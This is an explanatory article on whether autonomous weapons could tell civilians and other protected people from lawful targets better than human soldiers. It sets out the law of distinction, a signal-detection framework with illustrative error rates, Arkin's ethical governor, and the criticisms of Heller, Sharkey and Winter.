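# Whether autonomous weapons could tell protected people from lawful targets better than human soldiers

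## What the law asks an attacker to tell apart, and how discrimination is measured

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, requires every attacker to distinguish between people who may lawfully be attacked and people the law protects. Roboticists, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether autonomous weapons could do this better than human soldiers. Supporters of the idea point out that a machine feels no fear or anger and has no life to defend. Critics reply that the task requires an understanding of context and intention that machines lack.

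Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, observe that both sides of the debate rely on a comparison between soldiers and machines that nobody has made systematically. Writers on the subject have discussed the technical limits of machines at length but have mostly ignored soldiers' mistakes. Trabucco and Heller would split each legal rule into the recognition tasks it contains, measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task now, estimate how much either could improve, and then map the combat situations in which one outperforms the other. Doing this requires knowing what the law requires an attacker to recognise and how to score an observer who gets some cases right and others wrong.

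### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definition of an autonomous weapon covers more than humanoid robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description called the "target profile". The person who activated it does not choose which particular object or person will trigger the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen.

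None of this requires artificial intelligence, and armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, includes the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar signals. The ICRC includes landmines, active protection systems (which defend a vehicle by destroying incoming projectiles) and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a human has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the final decision to a human.

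Governments have settled on similar wording. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the chair of a United Nations expert group, who described a lethal autonomous weapon as combining weapons with components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026), and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. On this understanding, human planners who pick out one particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class of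 objects and the system determines which members of the class to strike, the system still falls within the definition.

Most existing autonomous weapons never have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian. According to the ICRC, they attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and while an operator who can intervene is watching. A weapon that identifies targets by the sonar signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to sink a merchant ship. Any good safety record for naval guns is therefore weak evidence that a weapon that attacks people could tell fighters from civilians.

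### Whom the law protects

The principle of distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or others who are protected. Its main written source is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one.

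Some states have not joined the treaty, including Turkey, which reminded the United Nations group of this in September 2026. The ICRC nevertheless regards distinction as customary law, which arises from state practice and binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

A protected person is anyone an attacker may not target. Civilians are the largest class. Medical staff and chaplains are protected too, even when they belong to the armed forces. *Victim status*, Every Casualty Counts' guide to the legal categories, draws on the ICRC's study of customary law to add humanitarian relief workers, peacekeepers and journalists.

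Protected people and lawful targets can look alike even where the rule is simple. Article 65 of the Protocol lets civil-defence workers carry light personal weapons to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection. Article 42 protects a person who parachutes from an aircraft in distress but not airborne troops, so an attacker who sees two people parachuting may be allowed to shoot at only one of them.

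Fighters become protected once they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers a fighter who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It protects anyone the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. Wood reads this to mean that the attacker's own belief is irrelevant, so a soldier who fails to notice raised hands in plain view cannot use that failure as a defence.

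For surrender, the word "clearly" puts part of the burden on the person surrendering. Wood argues that attackers need not guess at secret intentions, because the surrendering fighter has to make them visible, for instance by laying down arms and raising his hands. But according to the ICRC, there is no single legally agreed sign of surrender, and states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France take it to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as an offer to talk. Wounds are also hard to judge, because a badly wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target but may become a protected person seconds later, when he loses consciousness.

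Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, but it is hard to decide what counts as direct. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) summarises, sets three conditions that must all be met. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. The causal link between the act and that harm must be sufficiently close. And the civilian must have designed the act to support one side against another.

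The causal condition draws fine distinctions. A civilian who plants and detonates a roadside bomb takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who assembles or smuggles its components does not. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him, while a person who finances the weapons does not, even if the money was indispensable. The condition about purpose can separate two acts that would look identical on camera. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but is a lawful target while the theft lasts if he means to help the enemy.

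Time also matters. The ICRC's guidance considers, among other old puzzles, whether someone can be a protected farmer by day and a lawful target at night. In civil wars, an attacker must also ask whether a person belongs to an organised armed group, because the ICRC's *Civilian person* excludes members of such groups from the class of civilians. An attacker cannot reliably answer either question from one look at a person.

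### Doubt, and what an attacker can reasonably know

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The ICRC acknowledges that how much checking is feasible remains controversial and may depend, among other things, on how important and urgent it is to destroy the target.

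The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, and it comes from the Hostages Case, a war-crimes trial after the Second World War. Wood illustrates the rule with two attackers at the same trench. An infantryman clearing it can hear screams and look at an enemy before he fires, so he is legally expected to notice that the man is incapacitated. The pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the trench has almost no chance of noticing and is not expected to.

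A targeting mistake is not automatically a violation of the law. An attacker who checks everything feasible and still kills a civilian he reasonably took for a fighter has made an error but has not necessarily broken the law. This complicates any comparison between soldiers and machines, because a machine could do better than soldiers on errors but not on violations, or the reverse. The question of who discriminates better is mostly about errors, since a reasonable mistake does the civilian the same harm as an unlawful one.

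Autonomous weapons also change whose information matters and when. A soldier with a rifle can use what he sees in the last second before firing. Once an autonomous weapon is activated, no human chooses its targets, but the ICRC holds that a human must still make the legal judgement. The commander therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for changes he can reasonably foresee. Wood puts more weight on the equipment, arguing that a weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting limit what anyone can expect it to recognise, and that these limits determine where a commander may use it.

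Wood and the ICRC also differ over what counts as an "attack", which affects whether error rates have direct legal weight. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle. Wood argues that sending the drone respects distinction, because the commander has directed it at a military objective, and that the law even requires choosing the drone over the bomb, because fewer civilians die. For the ICRC, each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object is a separate attack. On that reading, when the drone shoots a janitor holding a broom, that false positive is an attack on a civilian, which the principle of distinction forbids.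 Wood's example also does not compare the drone with a soldier who enters the same building, which is the comparison that matters for most of the debate.

### Uniformed war and war among civilians

Attackers can most easily tell combatants from civilians when combatants identify themselves. Article 44 of the Protocol requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and Article 37 prohibits killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, to be wounded or to be surrendering. When two regular armies fight, most of the people on the battlefield wear distinctive clothing, and much of the military equipment does not look like anything civilians use. Wood describes distinction in such a war as largely object recognition, such as identifying a tank or an enemy uniform.

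In wars against irregular fighters, outward signs no longer reliably separate fighters from civilians. Under Article 44, fighters who cannot mark themselves keep their legal status if they carry their arms openly during an engagement and while visibly deploying for it. But where order has collapsed, civilians may also need to carry guns. Wood argues that attackers in such places should generally hold their fire until a person does something hostile, such as aiming a weapon at the attackers' comrades. He concedes that this leaves out lookouts, supply carriers and people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone, whose participation may be invisible to any observer. A cautious attacker would treat all of them as civilians until the evidence was conclusive, and would accept that some fighters get away.

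The division between the two settings is only rough. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for military purposes, which makes civilian and military vehicles harder to tell apart even in a war between regular armies.

Trabucco and Heller show that a single targeting decision can require several recognition tasks. In one of their scenarios, a civilian truck stands in an area where enemy forces operate. The attacker has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. In the other, a group of women cut grass with metal sickles near the site of earlier attacks. The attacker must recognise ordinary civilian clothing, avoid mistaking anything the women wear for a fighter's insignia, and see that they are cutting grass, not digging trenches, and holding sickles, not rifles. An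 observer who got each of four such steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 81% of the time.

### Two kinds of error

An observer who sorts people into lawful targets and protected persons can make two kinds of error. Treating a protected person as a lawful target is a wrongful targeting error, or false positive, and treating a fighter as protected is a miss. The hit rate is the share of fighters the observer correctly flags as targets, and the false-positive rate is the share of protected persons the observer wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a weapon could achieve a perfect hit rate by firing at everybody, or a false-positive rate of zero by never firing.

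Signal detection theory converts the two rates into two other numbers, one for skill and one for readiness to fire. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that everything an observer notices about a person (clothing, posture, an object in the hand) can be combined into a single score for how much that person resembles a fighter. Civilians' scores form a bell curve around a low average, and fighters' scores form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The curves overlap, and the observer flags everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off.

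The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity to the difference, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The position of the cut-off, relative to the midpoint between the averages, is the firing threshold, c:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.645 and z(5%) is about −1.645. When c is zero, the observer makes errors at the same rate for both classes. The observer fires on weaker evidence when c is negative and requires stronger evidence when c is positive.

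Calculating either number requires knowing whether each person in the sample was protected or a lawful target. On a shooting range, the experimenter knows this because they set up the targets. In war, it may remain unknown, and where protection depends on a person's purpose, investigators may still disagree years later.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical town, 20 fighters and 980 civilians are in the streets. An observer who classifies 95% of each group correctly (d′ ≈ 3.29, c = 0) flags 19 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters. More than two thirds of the 68 people flagged are therefore civilians, even though the observer is 95% accurate. The table shows how these numbers change when the threshold moves and when sensitivity improves. All figures are illustrative and calculated from the formulas, not taken from battlefield data.

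| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) | Fighters flagged, of 20 | Civilians wrongly flagged, of 980 | Fighters as share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | −0.5 | 19.7 | 124 | 14% |
| 3.29 | 0 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 3.29 | +0.5 | 17.5 | 16 | 53% |
| 4.00 | 0 | 19.5 | 22 | 47% |

With d′ fixed, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to −0.5 catches less than one extra fighter on average and wrongly flags 75 more civilians. Raising it to +0.5 spares 33 of the 49 civilians who would otherwise be flagged but misses more fighters. Only a higher d′ reduces both kinds of error at once, as the bottom row shows.

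This result is due in large part to the small share of fighters in the crowd, known as the base rate. On a front line with 980 enemy soldiers and 20 protected persons, the same observer, with the same skill, would flag 931 soldiers and one protected person. One can therefore learn little about the danger to civilians from a soldier's or machine's accuracy figure without knowing how many civilians are in view.

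The base rate also helps show what the presumption of civilian status could mean in practice. With c at zero, the observer flags anyone who looks even slightly more like a typical fighter than a typical civilian. But because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, a person right at that threshold has only a 2% chance of being a fighter, which is doubt in any ordinary sense of the word. To flag only people who are more likely than not to be fighters, this observer would have to raise c to about 1.2. He would then flag about 14 fighters and 2 civilians, and miss 6 fighters who might shoot at him.

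The law sets no such number. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating the required certainty as one fixed threshold, partly because real targeting does not work that way. If they are right, a good attacker has to adjust the threshold to the situation, and a single value of c for a whole war does not describe any attacker's duty.

The two sides of the debate correspond fairly well to the two numbers. Fear and anger may move the threshold, c, because a soldier who expects to be shot at has a strong reason to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses, while a machine that doesn't need to protect itself can wait. Understanding context affects d′, since an observer who knows why women would be carrying sickles near a village can tell apart cases that look alike to one who doesn't. Suppose a machine is unaffected by fear and anger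 but has a d′ of only 2. With c at zero, it wrongly flags about 155 civilians in the town, more than the 124 flagged by the trigger-happy observer in the table's top row. Raising c to 1 would cut that to 22, but the machine would then find only half of the fighters, and an army might not think it worth sending.

The match is not exact, because stress can also impair perception. Trabucco and Heller cite research in which the threat of harm narrows what people notice, which would lower d′ as well as shift c. An experiment has to record both rates to find out which of these happens, because a count of civilians shot doesn't show whether a soldier saw badly or saw well enough and fired anyway.

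## The argument that machines could discriminate better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the most prominent advocate of the view that robots could spare civilians more reliably than soldiers. The US Army Research Office funded his laboratory's work on a robot that would obey the law of war, and he described the results in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Its publisher, Routledge, claims only that the first steps towards robots that outperform soldiers ethically are within reach.

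In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin uses an Army survey of troops in Iraq and histories of past atrocities to argue that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to keep to the law amid the horror of battle. He gives six reasons for expecting future robots to do better, but does not say that existing ones would. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) repeats these reasons with small additions.

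Each reason for thinking that a robot could do better than a soldier has to support a difference in at least one of the previous section's two numbers. The robot could have a higher d′, meaning that it separates fighters from protected people better, or a higher c, meaning that it requires more evidence before firing.

### Six reasons

A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure that a man is holding a rifle may get shot, but a commander can order a robot to wait, accepting that it may be destroyed. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. The strategy would mainly raise c.

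Waiting could also raise d′ by giving the robot more looks at the same person. If every look gave independent evidence of equal quality, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of looks. Four looks would turn a d′ of 2 into a d′ of 4, and with c at zero, the number of civilians wrongly flagged in the previous section's hypothetical town would fall from 155 to 22. In practice, looks are rarely independent. A robot whose camera mistakes a broom for a rifle will probably make the same mistake a second later unless it moves closer or looks from the other side, and it can take the risk of moving more easily than a soldier can.

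However, an army has to choose to build robots that put civilian lives above their own existence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that robots should do this, but admit that there is no guarantee they will. Robots are expensive, so an army may want them to defend themselves, and a robot that escorts a patrol also has soldiers to protect. Remote control offers much of the same benefit, since a drone pilot is in no danger either. Yet Arkin points out that abuses with Predator and Reaper drones are well documented even though human operators were in charge, so taking the shooter out of danger is not enough to prevent abuses.

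Better sensors would raise d′. Arkin lists advanced cameras, radar that sees through walls, and acoustic and seismic detectors. These could help a great deal where the difference between a fighter and a civilian is physical, such as a rifle under a coat. They would help much less where the difference is the person's purpose, as with the thief at the military base, who is a lawful target only if he steals the weapons to help the enemy. Soldiers can also use many of these sensors, so a fair comparison would give soldiers and machines the same equipment.

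Designers can build weapons that have no fear, anger or frustration. If fear makes soldiers fire on weaker evidence, its absence should raise c. The experiments discussed later address whether emotion also damages perception or sometimes improves it. But anger also leads some soldiers to kill people they know to be civilians, and neither d′ nor c measures that, because the soldier has recognised his victims correctly. Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers concerns deliberate abuse of this kind. It gives him a reason to think robots would commit fewer crimes, but not that they would recognise civilians better. Even the claim about crimes depends on nobody ordering the robots to kill civilians, or on the robots refusing if ordered. Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots that can refuse an order.

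People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment". His example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Someone who discards contrary evidence has less information to judge by, which lowers d′, and someone who already expects an enemy may also need less evidence to fire, which lowers c. A program can give late evidence the same weight as early evidence, but it can still start from a bad assumption. If its operators enter a high prior probability of attack, or if its training examples came from places where nearly everyone was a fighter, it will need a lot of contrary evidence before it classifies anyone as a civilian.

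A machine can also combine information from more sources in the time available. Two independent sources with d′ values of 2 and 1.5 would give a combined d′ of 2.5 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The gain is smaller when the sources share a mistake, for example when two intelligence reports come from the same informant. Arkin supports this point with a military writer's prediction that future weapons will be too fast and too numerous for humans to direct. That is an argument for speed, which is in tension with his argument for patience because a machine that fires sooner has less time to look.

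Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations. This would not change the robot's own d′ or c. Arkin hopes that soldiers might behave better with an impartial witness present, and the Army survey, in which many troops said they would not report a comrade, suggests that some violations go unreported. But an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same job, so this is a weak reason for autonomous weapons in particular.

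### Better than soldiers, but only in some wars

Arkin asks that robots follow the law better than human soldiers do, without performing the mission any worse. He does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical. If robots met his standard, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them, and he compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies should use precision-guided munitions in cities.

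The condition about the mission makes the standard much harder to meet. Raising c alone means missing more fighters, so a robot needs a higher d′ to spare more civilians without missing more fighters. Patience and calm are therefore not enough unless they improve what the robot perceives. An army might relax the condition a little, since a fighter the robot misses may destroy only the robot. But most of the argument depends on sensors and software that did not exist when Arkin wrote.

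Arkin also limits where the robots would work. Under what he calls "bounded morality", they would carry out narrow missions in specific situations where a robot would not need a person's full moral faculties. They would assist soldiers, not replace them. He expected this to happen "not soon and not easily", and in wars between states before counterinsurgency, where fighters hide among civilians. This weakens the link between his evidence and his proposal, because the survey of troops in Iraq describes misconduct in a counterinsurgency, the kind of war he does not expect robots to be ready for.

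Arkin supported a moratorium in 2013, although campaigners sometimes treat him as an opponent of all restrictions. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for one that year, and Arkin agreed that armies should not deploy the technology until it met international standards. He thought existing law already required this, because it forbids the use of weapons that cannot adequately distinguish protected people from lawful targets. He considered an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable, and recalled that a pope had banned the crossbow in 1139, but he said he would not oppose a ban if international society decided on one.

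### The ethical governor

Arkin's group also built a prototype of the software that would make a robot obey the rules, and tested it in simulation. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and works as follows:

1. **Target data come in.** The perception software gives each possible target a label, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, operators set a minimum certainty, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the governor blocks the attack, and the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
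2. **The governor checks prohibitions.** It turns the data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and compares them with a list of forbidden attacks. Some prohibitions come from the law of war and stay in long-term memory. Others come from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when troops may use force. One match is enough to stop the attack.
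3. **It looks for an obligation to fire.** Even a lawful target is safe unless the robot's instructions positively require an attack on it.
4. **It weighs the expected civilian harm.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that will destroy the target with as little other damage as possible. It compares the remaining harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5.
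5. **It permits or suppresses the attack.** If it suppresses the attack, it reports the reason to the operator and to the robot's planning software.

In short, the robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, **and** no prohibition applies, **and** an obligation applies, **and** expected civilian harm ≤ the limit for that target.

The minimum certainty τ serves as the firing threshold. The default is not to fire, and in a summary published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin stresses that the obligation to fire has to come from a human commander.

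In one of the group's published tests, a simulated drone goes through every step. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and finds an enemy convoy inside the zone where it has permission to attack. A hospital is just west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. The control software proposes an attack. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" creates an obligation to attack it.

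The governor then has to find an acceptable way to attack. The target ranks only 2 out of 5 in importance, so the limit on civilian harm is low. The researchers had made up performance figures for each weapon, giving a missile a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and a bomb a 90% chance, so the governor tries the bomb first. It rejects release points from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartments, then permits an attack from one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

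The possible deaths in the taxi fall under proportionality, a separate rule that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The perception software had already labelled the convoy's vehicles as enemy, so the governor did not have to identify who was in the convoy.

Suppose the trucks are full of refugees, but the perception software labels them as an enemy convoy with a certainty above τ. No prohibition matches, because the data do not identify the passengers as civilians, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys still applies. The passengers also don't count as civilian harm, so the governor searches for the release point that spares the hospital and reliably kills the refugees. The governor applies its rules correctly to a false label, and none of its later checks can catch the mistake.

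In another published test, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. This check relies on the software's map, so it would not protect civilian mourners in an open field if they were mislabelled as soldiers.

Raising τ helps only if the certainty figure matches the real probability that the target is a fighter. If the designers calibrated it on test images with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, then in the hypothetical town, where fighters are rare, only 28% of the men whom the software labels "fighter, 95% certain" would be fighters. A governor with τ at 95% would allow attacks on every man given that label.

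Arkin acknowledges this dependence. His list of "daunting problems" that remain includes telling combatants from noncombatants and recognising people who are hors de combat. The governor's program relabels a target who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant and sends friendly troops a request to take him prisoner, but other software must first have detected the surrender.

The governor would be more useful for stopping a robot or commander from identifying a target correctly and then attacking it in a forbidden way. Even there its protection is limited, because the design allows humans to override it. A commander's anger or haste could therefore still affect the decision. Arkin and colleagues paired the governor with a "responsibility advisor" and examined what such overrides would mean.

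Researchers have since used similar designs for easier tasks. In the UNODA paper, Arkin describes underwater vehicles that stay out of forbidden areas and a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver go wrong. But he says the field is still in the early stages of basic research and use in battle is likely "a decade or two away".

### The idealised human

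Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, sets aside fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do.

Heller first argues that much of distinction depends on outward signs, such as uniforms and raised hands, rather than hidden intentions, and so requires less human understanding. Critics reply that people can fake these signs. Heller answers that fighters have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and would have stopped if human soldiers could usually tell.

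Heller discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. He thinks a machine could recognise obvious toys at least as well as a soldier could, and could understand the mother if she shouted something like "put down your toys". But he concedes that if the guns look real and her words are ambiguous, a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing.

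Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the children are now fifteen-year-old boys. To spare them, he must read the mother's expression as fear and not anger, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. A rested observer could do all this, but Heller argues that people often fail to make correct judgements they are capable of making, and he cites many experiments on bias, exhaustion and stress. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes these weapons, would respond by training soldiers better. Heller doubts this would work, because the known techniques for correcting bias require time to reflect, which soldiers in combat often lack.

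This argument is a good answer to anyone who says that a machine must match a perfect soldier. It also relies on a standard that many critics accept. Heyns, for example, wrote that if robots could comply with the law better than humans, there might be an obligation to use them.

But the argument gives reasons to expect less of human soldiers without showing that any machine does better. Heller compares tired, frightened soldiers with mostly future machines, whose success he calls "only a matter of time". The machine results he cites come from much easier settings, such as software that sorts photographs of consumer products and a security system that spots weapons. A fair comparison would put the machine in realistic conditions too, with mud on its lens, an opponent trying to fool it, and operators who may have entered the wrong target profile. Some of the experiments he reviews found that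 people demanded less certainty before shooting, not that they recognised objects less well. Those results support using a machine with a higher c, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have a higher d′.

### The missing comparison

In 2022, Trabucco and Heller proposed settling the question by measurement. Their six-step programme, outlined at the start of the previous section, would test soldiers and machines on the same tasks, estimate how far each could improve, and map where each would comply better. They described such systematic comparison as "entirely non-existent". Their own analysis, which they call "merely an impressionistic" one, uses the two scenarios described in the previous section, the parked truck and the women cutting grass. They give machines the advantage in observation and endurance, but expect them to have trouble recognising objects in dense cities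 and accept that machine judgement lags behind that of humans. The grass-cutting scenario is a real incident from Afghanistan, in which American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, killed one of the group and injured four. Trabucco and Heller have no trial of a machine in the same situation to compare with this human failure.

They also suggest avoiding the hardest cases by letting a weapon attack only kinds of target that are unquestionably lawful. This would protect civilians largely by not attacking fighters whose status is unclear. Such a weapon could satisfy the law and still fail Arkin's standard, because it might perform the mission worse than soldiers would.

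The programme would be difficult to carry out. Soldiers and machines would have to judge the same scenes, with a realistic share of civilians in them. The soldiers would need to be tired and under pressure, which a laboratory can only partly arrange, and to have their normal background knowledge, such as what farmers in the area carry at harvest time. Testing with short video clips would deprive them of that knowledge and could make the machines look better than they are. Estimates of how far each side could improve are forecasts, so people could still disagree about them even after a careful study.

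In a later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in uncertain images while a robot advised them. The task is close to the one Trabucco and Heller had in mind, but the experiments measured trust in the advice, not whether a machine would do the job better alone. In one experiment, people's trust did not depend on whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

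The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* presents work by Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, who question the assumptions behind comparing humans with AI and ask how useful the comparison is for judging whether an attack is lawful. In practice, a soldier and a machine often work on the same decision, as when software labels the people and objects in a soldier's view. The Australian Army Research Centre reports no evidence yet that such labels reduce errors or lead to more ethical decisions, partly because there has been so little testing.

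## The argument that distinction needs understanding machines lack

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept that a machine feels no fear and still doubt that it would spare more civilians, because they think it would not understand what it sees. This is an argument about d′ and not about the firing threshold. (A different objection, that letting a machine kill offends human dignity, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.)

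### Sharkey's three objections

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in 2010 that no robot or AI system had "the necessary properties to enable discrimination between combatants and civilians". In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he named three things that robots lacked.

Sharkey argued that one thing machines lacked was adequate sensing. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might show that something was a human being, he wrote, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise faces in still pictures, but he doubted they would help against moving targets or from the air, and he pointed out that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

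Sharkey also argued that autonomous weapons lacked a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write as code. A computer carries out procedures that someone has spelled out in full, which Sharkey compared to a knitting pattern. The law doesn't supply such a procedure. According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant.

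Robots also lacked common sense and awareness of the battlefield, so they would fail at distinction even with perfect sensors. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, for example, detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives onto it if it is not. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft site or is on the roof of a school.

Sharkey thought machines might achieve limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. He suspected no computer could ever discriminate as well as humans, because the necessary common-sense reasoning might be computationally intractable. He acknowledged that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind, but said nobody should count on one when innocent lives were at stake.

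He also thought that roboticists misled themselves with words, and used Arkin's work as his example. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had warned that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Arkin's ethical governor would work as before if the label "combatant" in its input were replaced with "G0034", because nothing inside it connects the label to the person in front of the weapon.

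### Which objections have aged

The objection about sensing no longer holds in the form Sharkey gave it. General-purpose AI models, which are trained for many tasks, can describe what people in a photograph are wearing, holding and seem to be doing. This ability took about a decade to develop, rather than fifty years. The accuracy of such descriptions through smoke, at long range or from a moving drone has to be tested.

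A model can learn from labelled examples or take an instruction in ordinary language, so nobody has to write down what a civilian looks like. The objection about definitions now applies to the labels, which someone has to supply. A soldier in uniform is easy to label, but a picture of a man with a mobile phone doesn't show whether he is a lookout, so the labeller must find out from another source or guess. And because the law defines civilians by what they are not, they have no typical appearance for a model to learn.

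A model trained on such examples may learn a shortcut. In 2023, the State of Palestine warned the United Nations expert group that a system might "associate all military-aged males with combatancy", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Suppose that 19 of the 20 fighters and a quarter of the 980 civilians in the earlier hypothetical town are men of military age. A system that flagged every such man would have a d′ of about 2.3, which might look good in a test report, but it would flag 245 civilians along with the 19 fighters. It would flag them all because of their age and sex, which are not lawful reasons to attack anyone.

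The objection about common sense has weakened the most, although part of it remains. General-purpose models now have a great deal of everyday knowledge, such as that people cut grass with sickles and that children play with toy guns, so Sharkey's suspicion that the problem is intractable looks much less plausible. But battlefield awareness also requires facts that no training set contains, such as who owns the truck by the well and whether anyone fired from that house last night. A soldier on his tenth patrol through a village may know these things, while one who arrived yesterday doesn't. An army could supply some of this missing information to a machine, and a machine with access to every patrol report might have more of it than either soldier.

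### Observation, recognition and judgement

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, divides the task differently, saying that distinction requires observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. For example, a soldier or machine might observe a man with a long metal object and recognise the object as a rifle, but would then have to judge whether the man is a fighter, a guard or a farmer afraid of robbers.

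Winter found that machines may already surpass people at observation and recognition but that the machines' judgement remained "significantly more limited". He concluded that deploying autonomous weapons based on 2020 technology would be unlawful.

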